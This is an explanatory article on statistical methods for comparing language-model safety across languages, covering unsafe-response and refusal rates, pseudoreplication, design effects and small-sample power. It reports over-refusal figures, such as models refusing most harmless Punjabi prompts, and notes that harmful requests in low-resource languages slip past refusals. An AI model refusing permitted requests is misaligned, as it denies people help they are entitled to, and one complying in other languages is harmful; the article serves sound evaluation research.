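# Statistical Pitfalls in Comparing AI Model Safety Across Languages

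## What cross-language safety comparisons measure and claim

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing, usually with far more English than any other language. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, and this safety training also relies heavily on English. Cross-language safety comparisons test whether the model still refuses when someone makes the same request in another language. In early tests, refusals often failed in languages with little digital text. Researchers have since tried to explain the differences between languages by the amount of training data, the grammar or the script. Whether the results support these explanations depends on how the tests produce their numbers.

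### The usual test

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) ran a typical comparison in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts (the text a user sends to a model) from an existing English collection and used Google Translate to translate them into the other official languages of the European Union, for a total of 24 languages including English. They sent every version to five models, then used another model, GPT-4o mini, to label each of the 24,000 answers as accepted, rejected or unclear.

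Other studies differ in where their prompts come from, how many languages they cover and who judges the answers. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many simply machine-translate an English set, while others use human translators, write new prompts by hand or collect text from social media. Multilingual datasets typically cover 8 or 10 languages, and only a few reach 24 or more. People can judge the answers, but there are so many that another model usually does it, and people check a sample. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), the AI judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 examples.

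Studies also differ in how many answers they collect per prompt. A model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Some researchers therefore run each prompt several times. Aziz and colleagues instead made the models choose the most probable word at every step, which gives a single answer per prompt.

The product is a table with a label for every combination of model, prompt and language. An invented miniature, with two models, six prompts and three languages, could look like this:

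| Prompt | A, English | A, Swahili | A, Bengali | B, English | B, Swahili | B, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | refused | unsafe | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Harmful 2 | refused | unsafe | unsafe | refused | unsafe | refused |
| Harmful 3 | refused | refused | off topic | unsafe | refused | refused |
| Harmful 4 | unsafe | unsafe | refused | refused | off topic | refused |
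| Harmless 1 | answered | answered | refused | answered | answered | refused |
| Harmless 2 | answered | answered | answered | answered | refused | refused |

### Unsafe answers, refusals and over-refusal

The *unsafe-response rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. In the invented table, Model A answers one of four harmful requests harmfully in English, a rate of 25%. Its rate is 75% in Swahili and 25% in Bengali.

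The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. A high rate is desirable only for harmful requests, so harmful and harmless requests need separate figures. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests. Model B never answers harmfully in Bengali because it refuses every Bengali request, including harmless ones.

Real models differ in the same way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in 60 languages. Two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, had the same average unsafe-response rate of 0.4% on translated prompts, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. The 31.8% figure may be somewhat too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, but the difference between the models is still large. Over-refusal can also vary sharply between languages. In *IndicSafe*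 (2026), a test of South Asian languages, one small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

The unsafe-response rate and the refusal rate for harmful requests need not add up to 100%. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) asks its judge separately whether the model refused and whether the answer was harmful. An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, like the off-topic ones in the table. Such answers are common where a model handles a language badly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four fairly small models. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were deflections over language or failed attempts at an answer. A model can therefore have a low unsafe-response rate partly because it fails to answer properly, not only because it refuses.

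### Resource level

*Resource level* means how much digital text exists in a language. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways.

The older measure comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorted languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, using the number of labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages with almost no digital text, or 88% of those classified. Swahili fell into class 2, Bengali into class 3 and Korean into class 4.

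The other measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their training text. Kanepajs and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues use the same cut-offs: a high-resource language has more than 1% of the archive, a medium-resource language 0.1% to 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. Common Crawl computes the shares with a program that identifies the main language of each HTML page. The program can identify only 160 languages, so most of the world's languages have no share. The share is also only a stand-in for the mixture of languages in a model's training data, which developers seldom publish. Aziz and colleagues give that as their reason for using the crawl. The share also doesn't measure how many examples of safety training a model received in the language.

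Measures of how well-resourced a language is disagree, sometimes badly. Hindi is medium-resource by crawl share. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, counts Joshi's classes 4 and 5, which include Hindi, as high-resource. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) calls Hindi low-resource based on its 0.04% share of websites, while noting that no universal cut-off exists. Bengali is medium-resource by crawl share in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) and low-resource in the older safety benchmark MultiJail. Two papers on "low-resource languages" may therefore cover different sets of languages. Treating the share as a continuous number avoids the cut-offs, but it is still unclear what the share stands for. Researchers usually take its logarithm, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the step from 0.1%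 to 1%.

### Family, contact, script and structure

Languages also resemble one another to very different degrees, and for several reasons.

A *language family* is a group of languages descended from one ancestor. English, Russian and Bengali belong to the Indo-European family, but Swahili does not. Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026), the guide to a catalogue of the world's languages, counts 7,674 spoken languages in 246 families, plus 183 isolates, which have no known relatives. Its editors place two languages in one family only if inheritance explains their similarities better than contact or universals (tendencies that all languages share).

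*Contact* is influence between languages whose speakers interact. Prolonged contact can produce a *contact area*, a region whose languages have grown alike whatever their ancestry. In the Balkans, for example, Albanian, Greek, Bulgarian and Romanian belong to separate branches of Indo-European but share grammatical features that they did not inherit from their common ancestor.

*Script* does not reliably follow language family or contact. Swahili, Vietnamese and English are unrelated but all use the Latin alphabet, while Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language when spoken but use different scripts. According to *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026), 65% of writing systems are used for languages outside their inventors' own language family.

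*Typology* is the classification of languages by structure, such as word order or the way words take endings, regardless of ancestry. Japanese and Turkish both usually put the verb last, though linguists have not established that they are related. WALS Online, the web edition of the World Atlas of Language Structures, records properties of sound, grammar and vocabulary that 55 authors gathered from reference grammars and similar descriptions. Grambank is newer and more systematic. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties. Each feature is a question, such as whether the verb usually comes last in a clause with an object. The paper reports that 84% of the possible entries in WALS are missing.

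Researchers who study AI models often use a ready-made distance between languages instead of comparing individual features. They take it from URIEL, a knowledge base queried with a tool called lang2vec. URIEL describes each language with three lists of numbers, for its location, family tree and structure, and computes the distance between two languages on each. In *URIEL+*, Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) found that 31% of the languages for which URIEL offered distances had no structural data, and that the tool had silently filled the gaps with default values. It put Croatian and Serbian, which are mutually intelligible, at a structural distance of 0.90 on a scale where 0 means identical. Their revised version, URIEL+, gives 0.00. URIEL+ still lacks 87% of its structural values, and the gaps matter most for low-resource languages, which safety researchers most want to compare. Ng, Hoang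 and Lee (2025) also warn in *Less is More* that any single distance oversimplifies the relation between two languages.

### Slopes, intervals and p-values

Researchers relate safety to resource level by fitting a *regression*, which in its simplest form is a straight line through a plot of unsafe-response rates against the logarithm of crawl share. The *slope* is the average change in the rate for each one-unit increase in the logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, a slope of −4 means that the rate falls by an average of 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in share.

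When each answer is classified as harmful or not, researchers usually fit a logistic regression. Its slope describes how the odds of a harmful answer change, where the odds are the probability that an answer is harmful divided by the probability that it is not. Kanepajs and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm of crawl share multiplied the odds by about 0.83.

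A *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically differ from the true value if researchers repeated the study with fresh data. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2.3 with 400.

A *95% confidence interval* extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the estimate. If the slope of −4 has a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from about −6.9 to −1.1. The 95% refers to how often the method, over many valid uses, would produce an interval that contains the true value.

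The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true slope were zero and every other assumption of the analysis held. Here it is about 0.008, below the 0.05 threshold that researchers conventionally use for statistical significance. People with statistical training often misread the p-value as the probability that the true slope is zero, as Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants.

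As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a p-value tests a whole set of assumptions at once, and a small one does not show which of them is wrong. One common assumption is that the observations are independent. If they are not, the p-value can be tiny even when resource level makes no difference.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

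"This model is less safe in Swahili" is a claim about one model and one language. Testing it requires many harmful prompts of the kinds that matter, with English and Swahili versions that mean the same thing, and a judge that is equally accurate in both languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, with 100 pairs of English and Somali prompts in seven categories of harm. More prompts make the estimate more precise, and no third language is needed. The unsafe-response rate can rise or fall outside English. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo's rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% on translated prompts, while Llama's fell from 13.0% to 5.3%.

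The claim that "models are less safe in low-resource languages" covers languages and models that nobody tested. Aziz and colleagues found that three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The lower figure is an average over six languages, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Testing more prompts would improve the estimates for those six but provide no evidence about other languages. Supporting the general claim requires testing a range of models in enough languages, chosen to represent the rest, and accounting for similarities among those languages in the analysis. Kanepajs and colleagues tested five models in 24 languages, 20 of them Indo-European, and found the expected relationship in two of the models.

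If scarce data causes the difference, then giving a language more text while changing nothing else about it would reduce the difference. Even a perfect correlation across a well-chosen set of languages would not establish this, because languages with little text also differ from English in other ways. The best evidence would come from an experiment that trains otherwise identical models on different amounts of Swahili and compares their unsafe-response rates. Without such an experiment, researchers can look for languages that are similar in family, structure and script but have different amounts of data.

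Researchers who attribute weaker safety in a language to a shortage of data would also have to specify which data they mean. More ordinary Swahili text might help a model recognise a harmful request, whereas examples of refusals in Swahili might teach it to refuse one. Aziz and colleagues found some evidence that models can recognise harmful requests without refusing them. In all three of their models, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages still did so, though at a lower level, in languages where the models often failed to refuse. If this holds more widely, a shortage of text could be part of the cause, but adding more text might not fully solve the problem.

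## What counts as one observation: prompts or languages

A study that gives a model 100 prompts in each of 24 languages collects 2,400 answers, but the sample size can be 2,400 or 24, depending on the research question. Standard errors and p-values depend on this number, so an analyst who uses the wrong one can make weak evidence look strong.

### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) described this problem in ecology in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. He imagined a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds 1 metre and 10 metres down in a lake. The researcher leaves eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, then compares the two groups a month later. A significance test on the 16 bags can show that leaves rot at different speeds at those two spots, but not that the two depths differ, because two spots at the same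 depth might differ just as much. To compare depths, the researcher would have to spread the bags over several spots at each depth. Each spot would then count as one observation, measured using its bags.

Hurlbert called this mistake *pseudoreplication*. In its most common form, an analyst counts repeated measurements of the same unit as if they were independent units. The data and the test can both be sound. Here, the 16 bags are good evidence about the two spots, and the mistake is using them to test a claim about depth. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that applied significance tests or similar methods.

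In a cross-language safety test, the prompts correspond to the bags, the languages to the spots and resource level to depth. If a researcher gives a model 1,000 harmful prompts in English and the same 1,000 in Swahili, the test will measure the difference between those two languages very precisely. But for a claim about resource level, the sample contains only one high-resource language and one low-resource language, however many prompts the researcher uses.

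The same mistake can occur when researchers run each prompt several times. Five answers to each of 100 prompts are not 500 independent observations, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer once is likely to do so again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each prompt, then computing the standard error from those averages. Repeated answers still reduce the variance (the square of the standard error). In Miller's example, where prompts vary evenly from very easy to very hard, a second answer per prompt cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half. The total reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected, because the choice of prompts remains a source of error.

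### Two regressions on the same answers

Kanepajs and colleagues related unsafe answers to the logarithm of crawl share in two ways, and comparing them shows how the choice of unit affects the result. All five models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are useful here mainly as a statistical illustration.

The main analysis fitted a logistic regression for each model to 2,400 observations, one per answer to a harmful prompt. A second analysis, done as a check, fitted a straight line for each model to 24 observations, one per language, each being the percentage of harmful prompts that the model accepted in that language. Both analyses adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, since testing several models makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

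| Model | Slope, 2,400 answers (log-odds) | Adjusted p | Slope, 24 rates (percentage points) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.369 | −0.11 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 0.000 | −1.05 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.367 | −0.15 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | 0.369 | 0.23 | 0.498 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | 0.000 | −1.59 | 0.001 |

A p-value reported as 0.000 is below 0.0005. For GPT-4o, the p-value is more than twenty times as large when the analysis uses 24 rates. The two regressions also differ in form, so the change of unit may not explain the whole gap. Both significant results remain significant, so the study's conclusion about these two models doesn't depend on the larger number of observations. But the evidence for GPT-4o is much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

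The second analysis is the better guide to the slope, because resource level varies only between languages. All 100 Maltese answers have the same crawl share, 0.0044%, so they produce a single point on a plot of unsafe-response rate against crawl share. Another 100 Maltese prompts would make the height of that point more precise but would not add a new point.

Suppose a model does badly in Maltese for a reason unrelated to the amount of text, such as an odd feature of the translations. That reason affects all 100 answers. A logistic regression that assumes independent answers treats them as 100 pieces of evidence that scarce text goes with unsafe answers, when they are really one. With enough prompts, the standard error of its slope would shrink almost to zero, even if the 24 points were scattered widely around the line and another 24 languages would have given a different slope.

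The 24 points also contribute unequally. The precision of the slope depends on how widely the languages are spread along the horizontal axis, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the average. English, with 43.8% of the crawl, and Irish and Maltese, with less than 0.01% each, account for about two thirds of that sum. An unusual result in any of the three could change the slope noticeably. Most of these languages are also related, so even 24 may overstate the number of independent observations.

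### How much 2,400 answers are worth

How much information the 2,400 answers carry depends on how alike the answers within a language are. Label each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not, and let σ² be the variance of these labels. Suppose that any two answers in the same language have a correlation of ρ, while answers in different languages are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum of *m* answers in one language then has two parts. The answers' own variances contribute *m*σ², and the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different answers contribute ρσ² each. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

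Variance of a language's rate = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Averaging over several groups of equal size leaves the factor unchanged. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

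With 100 prompts per language and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so 2,400 answers give about as much information as 805 independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the effective sample size is about 403. If all the answers within a language were identical, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 24, one per language.

Correlations as small as 0.02 and 0.05 correspond to ordinary differences between languages. At an average unsafe-response rate of 10%, ρ = 0.02 means that the languages' true rates have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 4 percentage points, and ρ = 0.05 means about 7 points.

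The formula above is for an average rate, but nearly the same factor applies to the slope. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, give the textbook version for regression, in which the inflation depends on how strongly the errors and the predictor are each correlated within groups. Crawl share is constant within a language, so the predictor's correlation is 1 and the correlation in the errors has its full effect. For the slope, ρ reflects only the differences between languages that resource level doesn't explain. If ρ is 0.02, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one that assumes independent answers, so a slope that appears to be 4 standard errors from zero is only 2.3 away. If ρ is 0.05, the slope is 1.6 standard errors away, which is not statistically significant.

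Kanepajs and colleagues do not report ρ, but a rough calculation from their slopes and p-values suggests it was below 0.02 for both GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. Their data therefore probably lost less information than these examples, which would also explain why both results held in the second analysis.

They list as a limitation that 100 prompts per language may be too few, but they don't mention that 24 languages may also be too few. Which shortage matters more depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.05, doubling the prompts to 200 per language raises the effective sample size only from 403 to 438, while doubling the languages to 48 raises it to 807. However many prompts the researchers add, 24 languages can't provide more information than 24/0.05, or 480, independent answers. If ρ is lower, this limit is higher and extra prompts help more.

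Analysts seldom know ρ in advance. One solution is a *clustered standard error*, which uses the data to estimate how strongly errors are correlated within each group. With few groups, this standard error tends to be too small. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, well above 24 languages, and puts the false positive rate at 8% to 12%, instead of the nominal 5%, when there are 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which the usual clustered intervals failed for small tests, while a Bayesian model that included the grouping did better.

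A regression on one rate per language avoids estimating ρ, because the scatter of the 24 points around the line includes both the chance variation among prompts and the real differences between languages. This works best when all languages have the same number of prompts, as they did here.

### Using the same prompts in every language

Most studies translate one set of prompts into every language, so answers to the same prompt also resemble one another across languages. A model may refuse a blatant request for help with a crime in all 24 languages and comply with a borderline one in most of them. This second kind of dependence makes some estimates less precise and others more precise.

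An average over all the languages is less precise than one from 2,400 independent answers, because the answers come from only 100 different requests. Miller shows the size of the effect with MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for one model's score. Grouping each question with its translations gave 1.62, almost twice as much.

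Comparisons between languages benefit from the same dependence. If a set of prompts happens to be unusually provocative, it raises the unsafe-response rate in both English and Swahili, and subtracting one rate from the other removes most of that shared error. Miller gives the formula for two models answering the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model in two languages, A and B:

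Variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of prompts, and the variances are of the individual labels. The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to get unsafe answers in both languages.

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely in English and 20 of 100 in Swahili. If each language had a separate set of prompts, the difference of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Now suppose both languages used the same prompts, and 8 drew unsafe answers in both languages, 2 only in English and 12 only in Swahili. The standard error falls to 3.6 percentage points, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors above zero instead of 2.0. The researcher gets this extra precision without adding prompts, but only by analysing each prompt's two answers as a pair.

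Using the same prompts in every language similarly helps in estimating the slope. A provocative set of prompts raises all 24 points together, so the line moves up without its slope changing much. The benefit is smaller when a prompt's difficulty varies between languages, for instance because one translation is clumsy. Shared prompts make the differences between points more precise, but they don't increase the number of languages or remove the variation between languages that resource level doesn't explain. Mixed-effects models can account for variation among prompts and among languages together.

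### A fixed list of languages or a sample

Whether languages should count as observations depends on the research question. If a study asks how a model behaves in 24 particular languages, those languages are *fixed*. A repeat of the study might use different prompts but would use the same languages, so only the prompts add sampling error. If the study asks how models behave in low-resource languages generally, the 24 are a *sample*. A repeat could use other languages, so the standard error has to include the variation between languages.

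*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, draws the same distinction for test questions. It separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs wider confidence intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population.

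*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, September 2025) treats languages, too, as a sample. It divides the variation in multilingual test scores into variation between languages and variation within them, which comes from randomness in the models and the choice of test items. On a question-answering test in 12 languages, the scores of four language models had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages, on a scale from 0 to 100. Within a language, scores from repeated tests had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 to 1.5 points on average.

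They then resampled languages on another task, named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They used 61 datasets in 51 languages and three older multilingual models, Glot500, mBERT and XLM-R, which need further training for each task. The researchers who built the collection had trained each model in two ways, on each dataset separately and on all of them combined, ten times each with different random starting points.

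Sälevä and colleagues simulated 5,000 repetitions of the whole test for each version. In the first simulation, they varied the training run and the test items but kept all 61 datasets. In the second, they also drew 61 datasets at random from the original 61 each time, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. The table gives the standard error, in points, of the average score.

| Model and training data | Datasets fixed | Datasets resampled |
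|---|---|---|
| Glot500, combined | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Glot500, separate | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| mBERT, combined | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| mBERT, separate | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| XLM-R, combined | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| XLM-R, separate | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The standard errors grew by a factor of 1.7 to 5.4. Comparisons between models also became less certain. Glot500 beat XLM-R by 2.4 standard errors when all 61 datasets were fixed and both models were trained on the combined data. The lead was 1.2 standard errors in a further simulation with random subsets of ten datasets, partly because ten datasets provide less information than 61.

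These models did not have to refuse anything, so the factors don't apply directly to safety tests. The simulation also treated each dataset as a separate draw, although some languages had two datasets. A safety researcher with a table of answers can still use the same method: resample the prompts alone, then resample prompts and languages together, and report both standard errors.

### What a regulator of 24 languages needs to know

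Kanepajs and colleagues tested every official language of the European Union, so an EU regulator might object that these languages are not a sample and that concerns about other languages are irrelevant.

The objection is right when the goal is to describe the 24 languages. A companion article, *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017), discusses an analyst who has data on all 50 US states. If the question is how the average outcome differs between two groups of states, the analyst knows the answer exactly and the standard error is zero. More generally, sampling error shrinks as the sample covers more of the population, and it reaches zero when the sample covers all of it.

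The remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts, because the regulator has only 100 per language. A paired analysis of the prompts is enough to test whether a model gives more unsafe answers in the three low-resource languages on the list (Latvian, Irish and Maltese) than in the other 21. Even the slope is a legitimate summary of the 24 rates, as long as nobody reads it as a general law.

The regulator might also ask in which languages the model is less safe than in English. That requires 23 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the model were equally safe in every language, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would give a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) adapts methods that control this risk. They provide a lower limit on the number of datasets where a difference is real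 and a way to identify those datasets. One version makes no assumption about how the datasets depend on each other, so it suits tests that use the same prompts in every language.

The objection fails once the regulator draws conclusions about other languages. The 24 languages are all the official EU languages, but they are a tiny fraction of the world's languages, and nobody chose them at random. Kanepajs and colleagues recommend testing safety in all natural languages, partly because someone seeking a harmful answer can use any language the model understands. Their results can support that recommendation only if the pattern holds in other languages, and the evidence for that comes from at most 24 languages.

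It also fails for causal claims, even if the regulator never looks beyond the 24. Suppose the European Union is deciding whether to pay for more Maltese text in the hope of making models safer in Maltese. It needs to compare the model's behaviour with the present amount of Maltese text to its behaviour with more, but it can observe only the first. Abadie and colleagues make this point about the 50 US states. An analyst can know every state's minimum wage and average earnings and still not know what average earnings in any state would have been under a different minimum wage. Their standard errors for causal effects therefore stay above zero even with data on the whole population. Those standard errors also assume that policies were assigned to states at random, but the amount of Maltese text was not determined at random.

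For some causal questions, the right unit is the prompt rather than the language. Abadie and colleagues argue that a study's design should determine whether analysts adjust standard errors for clustering. Analysts should adjust if the population contains groups missing from the sample, or if whole groups received the same treatment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new safety instruction works across the 24 languages, and decides at random, for each prompt in each language, whether the model gets the instruction. Every language then has prompts with and without the instruction, so the prompts are the units to count when estimating the average effect over those 24 languages. Clustering by language could make the standard error far too large. In a simulation of this kind, with 100 groups that made up the whole population, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the correct one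 was 0.004. A researcher can't randomize resource level this way, because a language such as Maltese has the same crawl share for every prompt.

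## How little a sample of ten languages can show

Adding prompts makes the estimate of each language's unsafe-response rate more precise, but it does not reduce the differences between languages that resource level does not explain. In a study of ten languages, those differences limit what the results can show.

### A limit that more prompts cannot raise

Medical researchers face the same limit when they test a treatment on whole clinics or villages. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support workers for new mothers. The region had 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm of the trial, and the planners hoped to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If outcomes within a team had a correlation of 0.07, the smallest rise the trial could detect with 80% *power* was 12 percentage points,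 however many mothers it enrolled. Power is the probability that a study gets a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size is real.

With unlimited prompts, the same reasoning gives a rough formula for comparing two tiers of languages:

Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of languages in each tier and *s* is the standard deviation of the true rates within a tier. Neuwinger and colleagues publish rates for each language, which give an idea of *s*. For Olmo, the rates on translated prompts range from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If *s* is 6, a study with five languages per tier can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a study with 30 per tier can detect one of about 4 points. The formula somewhat understates the detectable difference when *k* is small.

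Pooling many small studies helps less than it might seem, because they tend to use the same languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted 219 languages in 242 datasets. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appeared in at least 19 datasets, while 48 languages appeared in only one.

### Correlations from ten languages

A correlation, *r*, measures how closely points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect downward line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. The smallest correlation that reaches *p* = 0.05 depends only on the number of languages, *n*:

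*r* = *t*/√(*t*² + *n* − 2)

For ten languages, *t* is 2.31 in a standard statistical table, so *r* must be at least 0.63 or at most −0.63.

Suppose a study of ten languages finds a correlation of −0.70 between the logarithm of crawl share and the unsafe-response rate. The usual way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts *r* to a scale where its standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3). Here −0.70 becomes −0.867, with a standard error of 0.378, so the interval runs from −1.608 to −0.126. Converted back to correlations, it runs from −0.92 to −0.13. This range is consistent with resource level accounting for anywhere from less than 2% to 85% of the variance between languages.

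| Languages | Smallest significant *r* | 95% interval for *r* = −0.70 | Power if the true *r* is −0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | −0.92 to −0.13 | about 30% |
| 24 | 0.40 | −0.86 to −0.41 | about 70% |
| 60 | 0.25 | −0.81 to −0.54 | about 99% |

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. If the true correlation is −0.50, a study of ten languages must observe −0.63 or stronger to get a significant result in the right direction, so every such result exaggerates the relationship. If editors and readers mostly notice significant results, the published correlations will be too strong on average.

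Nonsignificant results are just as easy to misread. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares ways of measuring how well language models predict text in ten languages. Its preferred measure had a correlation of −0.38 with the number of characters a language needs to express the same content (*p* = 0.28), and the paper counts this as evidence that text length does not bias the measure. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.81 to 0.33, so a strong bias remains possible. The paper argues that ten languages gave enough power because the other measures showed significant correlations, but those correlations were above 0.8, and power depends on effect size. Ten languages give about a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.9 and only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.4.

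### Three languages against three

Many studies compare tiers instead of fitting a line. With three high-resource and three low-resource languages, a researcher can test the difference without assuming anything about the shape of the data. If resource level made no difference, the three "low" labels would be equally likely to fall on any of the 20 possible groups of three languages. The strongest possible result, in which every low-resource language has a higher unsafe-response rate than every high-resource one, corresponds to just one of those groups. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, so its *p*-value cannot go below 2/20, or 0.10.

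Seven languages are still too few for a difference between two groups to reach significance at 0.05. They can be split into groups of three and four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible *p* is 2/35, or 0.057. This is why *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* warns that the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test based on ranks, never reaches 0.05 with seven or fewer observations. The minimum falls to 2/70, or 0.029, with four languages in each group, and to 0.008 with five in each.

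Olmo's unsafe-response rates differed widely between two tiers of languages. With about 2,900 prompts per language, the rates were 2.4% in French, 3.0% in Chinese and 3.9% in German, against 15.2% in Zulu, 16.8% in Yoruba and 21.8% in Hausa. A *t*-test on these six rates gives *p* ≈ 0.002, but it assumes that the rates within each tier follow a bell curve with the same spread, and three languages per tier are too few to check this.

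A different choice of six languages from the same table reverses the result. Japanese, Polish and Turkish have far more digital text than Amharic, Armenian and Tagalog, yet all three have higher unsafe-response rates (9.7%, 12.5% and 14.1%, compared with 7.8%, 9.3% and 9.3%). Both sets were chosen to make the point, but a researcher who tests only six languages can't tell which kind of set they have.

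### One language can decide the slope

A language has high *leverage* when its resource level is far from the average, so it can pull the fitted line towards itself. English is usually the high-leverage language, and it also differs from the others in ways that crawl share does not measure, such as how much safety training is done in it and whether its prompts are translations.

A single language can produce a statistically significant correlation in a sample of ten. In an invented example, nine languages have crawl shares evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 1%. From the smallest share to the largest, their unsafe-response rates are 14, 18, 12, 16, 15, 16, 12, 18 and 14%, which have no correlation with the logarithm of crawl share. Adding English, with 43.8% of the crawl and an unsafe-response rate of 1%, changes the correlation to −0.71 (*p* ≈ 0.02).

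English pulls the fitted line towards itself and ends up 4.7 points from it, closer than one of the other languages, so looking for points far from the line would not reveal the problem. *influence.ME* (Nieuwenhuis, te Grotenhuis and Pelzer, 2012) therefore recommends leaving out one group at a time, with all its observations, and refitting the model. For languages, this means removing all the English answers together, not one prompt at a time. In the example, removing English changes the slope from −3.3 points per tenfold increase in crawl share to zero.

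DFBETAS, a standard measure of a group's influence, is the change in the slope when the group is left out, divided by the slope's standard error without the group. A common rule of thumb flags absolute values above 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of groups. For ten languages the threshold is 0.63, and English scores about 2.7 in the example.

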